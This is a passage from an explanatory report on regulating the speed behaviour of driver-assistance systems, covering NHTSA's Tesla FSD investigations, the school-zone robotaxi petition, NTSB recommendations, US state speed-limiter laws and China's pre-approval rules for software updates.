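The 2023 recall is more directly about speed, but it does little to support owners who want the old setting back, because NHTSA's concern extended to speeds that drivers had chosen. If the agency applied the same reasoning to the profiles, Tesla could comply by capping them near the speed limit without restoring the driver's control.

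### The investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA opened a broader investigation on 7 October 2025, the same month Tesla introduced the new profiles. It covers all cars equipped with FSD (Supervised) or FSD Beta, an estimated 2,882,566. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

Most of the reports involved cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there.

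The agency accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car is always responsible for obeying traffic law. It therefore asks whether FSD's actions "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". A car that stops at a red light and then starts moving before the light turns green may give the driver almost no time to react.

Speeding fits this test less well. A car that settles at 60 in a 50 zone gives an attentive driver plenty of time to slow it down. The test fits better when the car accelerates suddenly after misreading a sign, or when a software update makes a familiar profile faster without the driver knowing. NHTSA also reserved the right to consider other kinds of traffic violations if it received evidence of them.

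By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports, for a total of 80, 38% more than in October. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, defines the alleged defect as responding to "traffic signals, signs, and/or lane markings" in a way that may break the law, or failing to warn the driver adequately. It then lists red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings. Speeding is not on the list, but it could fall within the general definition because speed limits are posted on signs.

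Some of NHTSA's questions to Tesla would produce useful evidence about speed. The company had to describe every warning that FSD gives when it "takes an action that may violate a traffic safety law". For each crash, Tesla had to reconstruct events from 30 seconds before the first violation, including the driver's steering, braking and acceleration, and say whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. If an incident involved speed, those records could show whether the software or the driver had increased it.

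NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day for not answering such a letter properly, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA agreed to an extension, and Electrek (2026) reported another in February, for crash data including video. NHTSA later gave Tesla until 13 April to provide its tests and design changes, which it agreed to limit to FSD (Supervised). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives 17 April as the last deadline for the detailed crash accounts. The case was still a preliminary evaluation six months after it opened.

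A separate investigation of FSD suggests how long a case can take to reach the next stage, an engineering analysis. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA began examining how the system copes with poor visibility. CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026) reported the upgrade in March 2026, 17 months later. At the upgrade, NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the case covered about 3.2 million cars. The case also matters for speed control, because a driver can no longer respond to fog by lowering the car's maximum speed.

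### Mad Max and the school zones

NHTSA contacted Tesla about the Mad Max profile in October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed posted speed limits. The agency wanted more information and stressed that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic law, Claims Journal reported. This was an inquiry, not a formal investigation of the profile, and NHTSA did not mention Mad Max in its December letter.

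NHTSA cannot give the same answer about a car with no driver. On 23 September 2026 it received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the number of such cars at 1,000 and lists four incidents and no crashes. Three of the incidents come from social media videos the petitioner supplied.

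NHTSA has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). It has 120 days from receiving the petition to decide, or until about 21 January 2027 (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

There is little evidence so far, but the petition could also affect ordinary owners. Larry Magid's Model 3 drove at 30 mph in a 20 mph school zone on the Standard profile, and Tesla now uses the same model for FSD and its Robotaxi service. If NHTSA found that the taxis' speed near schools was a defect, Tesla would have trouble defending the same behaviour in a customer's car, and its best argument would be that the customer can brake.

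### What crash reports miss

NHTSA's one regular source of data on Level 2 systems is a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which such a system was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

These reports can reveal facts that would otherwise not be public. In July 2025 a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed Stephen Field, the 82-year-old driver of another car. Local news coverage did not mention driver assistance, but Tesla had told NHTSA that it had verified driver assistance was on, according to Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026).

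The reports sometimes arrive late. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency opened an audit after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes.

The order's larger limitation for speed control is that it covers crashes but not traffic violations. A Tesla could drive 10 mph over the limit on every trip for a year without appearing in the data. NHTSA would learn about the speeding only if someone complained, and a driver who likes the speed has no reason to complain.

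### The Safety Board's recommendations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of NHTSA and can make recommendations, but it cannot order a recall or write a vehicle standard. Both agencies are investigating the crash near Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla driver had overridden FSD with the accelerator, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026).

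An earlier NTSB case shows how a driver's set speed can contribute to a crash. In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot was following another vehicle on a motorway in Mountain View, California, with its cruise control set to 75 mph. The car steered out of its lane towards a concrete barrier. With no vehicle ahead of it, it accelerated from 62 to 70.8 mph in the last three seconds before impact. The driver died. The acceleration increased the energy of the impact by about 30%.

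The set speed in that car was a target, so the system sped up to reach it as soon as the road seemed clear. Capping the car's speed at 65 mph, the limit on that road, would have reduced the force of the impact, but the car would still have hit the barrier. The NTSB's recommendations after the crash dealt mainly with monitoring drivers and restricting such systems to roads they can handle.

In 2023 the board recommended that NHTSA require intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in all new cars, as the European Union does, at least in a form that warns the driver. The recommendation followed its investigation of a crash in North Las Vegas in which a driver with a history of speeding ran a red light at 103 mph and nine people died.

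The NTSB's recommendation to Ford after the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash goes further, because it would restrict how far above the speed limit the system can drive. The board accepts that there may be some tolerance, which puts it closer to Germany's 10% than to the zero that Sweden's road administration wants. But it wants the tolerance to depend on the road and traffic, which neither a fixed margin nor a percentage does by itself.

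### Speed limiters for repeat offenders

The federal government regulates cars, while the states license drivers and write most traffic laws. This helps explain why states have required speed limiters only for people who have committed serious speeding offences.

Washington, D.C. passed a speed-limiter law in 2024, and Virginia and Washington State followed in 2025. Virginia's law took effect in July 2026 and lets courts order a limiter for drivers convicted of reckless speeding, who might otherwise lose their licence. Washington State's law takes effect in 2029. The device uses the car's location to find the speed limit and prevents the driver from exceeding it.

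Washington State lets these drivers override the limiter three times a month. This is much stricter than the rules for ISA in Europe or the limiters in New York City's municipal vehicles, which drivers can override as often as they like. Someone who drove 1,000 miles a month and overrode the limiter at the same rate per mile as New York's drivers would need four or five overrides a month.

A monthly quota of overrides suits a driver whom a court has found dangerous, because it allows some speeding in an emergency but not habitual speeding. It would suit ordinary drivers less well, because a driver whose car often misreads speed limits could use up the quota in a day.

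In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required all new cars to warn drivers who exceeded the speed limit by more than 10 mph. An earlier draft would have physically limited the car's speed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that vehicle safety standards were a federal matter and that a separate state rule would create a patchwork of rules.

A Virginia court can prevent a convicted driver from exceeding the speed limit at all, while other drivers in the state can buy a car that exceeds it by itself.

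### China's approval system

China, like Europe, approves vehicle models before they go on sale. Since February 2025, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has also required manufacturers to file software updates with it before sending them to cars. A company that wanted to replace a set speed with profiles in China would therefore have to notify the ministry first.

A fatal crash a month later increased the pressure for stricter rules. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province, under the driver's supervision, when it reached a stretch closed for roadworks. The car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over. About two seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at roughly 97 km/h, killing three people. At 116 km/h a car covers 64 metres in two seconds, so the driver had very little room to slow the car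 further.

In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems, which China calls combined driver assistance. It planned to apply the standard from 1 January 2027. The draft divides the systems into those that keep to a single lane, those that can also change lanes, and those that follow a navigation route. The systems would have to pass track and road tests and monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

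These requirements address the situation in Anhui more directly than a speed setting would. A maximum of 120 km/h, the usual top limit on Chinese motorways, would not have slowed the Xiaomi. Either the system needed to detect the roadworks sooner or the driver to lower the speed well before reaching them.

### Approval beforehand and correction afterwards

The European and American approaches differ most in who bears the burden of proof. In Europe, Tesla has to convince governments that its system is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Member states could press for a smaller offset before an EU-wide vote without proving that the larger one had caused a crash. In the United States, Tesla can offer Mad Max until NHTSA shows that it creates an unreasonable risk or persuades the company to change it.

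Crash data are a poor way to detect a small increase in risk. Suppose a faster profile causes 10% more major collisions on busy urban roads. At the rate Tesla reports for FSD on such roads, researchers would need about 4.3 billion miles of driving in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Gathering that evidence would take many years. NHTSA does not have to wait for it, because it can rely on what is already known about speed and crashes. Tesla, for example, recalled its rolling-stop feature even though there were no known collisions.

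Correcting systems after release also has advantages. Hundreds of thousands of owners will encounter some problems that a regulator cannot foresee when testing a system in advance, and NHTSA was able to identify a particular junction in Maryland from owners' complaints. Software updates also make recalls much faster and cheaper than when owners had to take their cars to a garage. But some drivers could use the rolling-stop feature for about 15 months before Tesla withdrew it, and other road users had no say in its use.

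Approval in advance does not guarantee a cautious result either. RDW approved the 50% offset even after long testing, and the Belgian test found an approved car repeatedly speeding. European regulators need reports from real-world driving as much as NHTSA does, and those reports would have to cover how often assisted cars exceed the limit as well as how often they crash.
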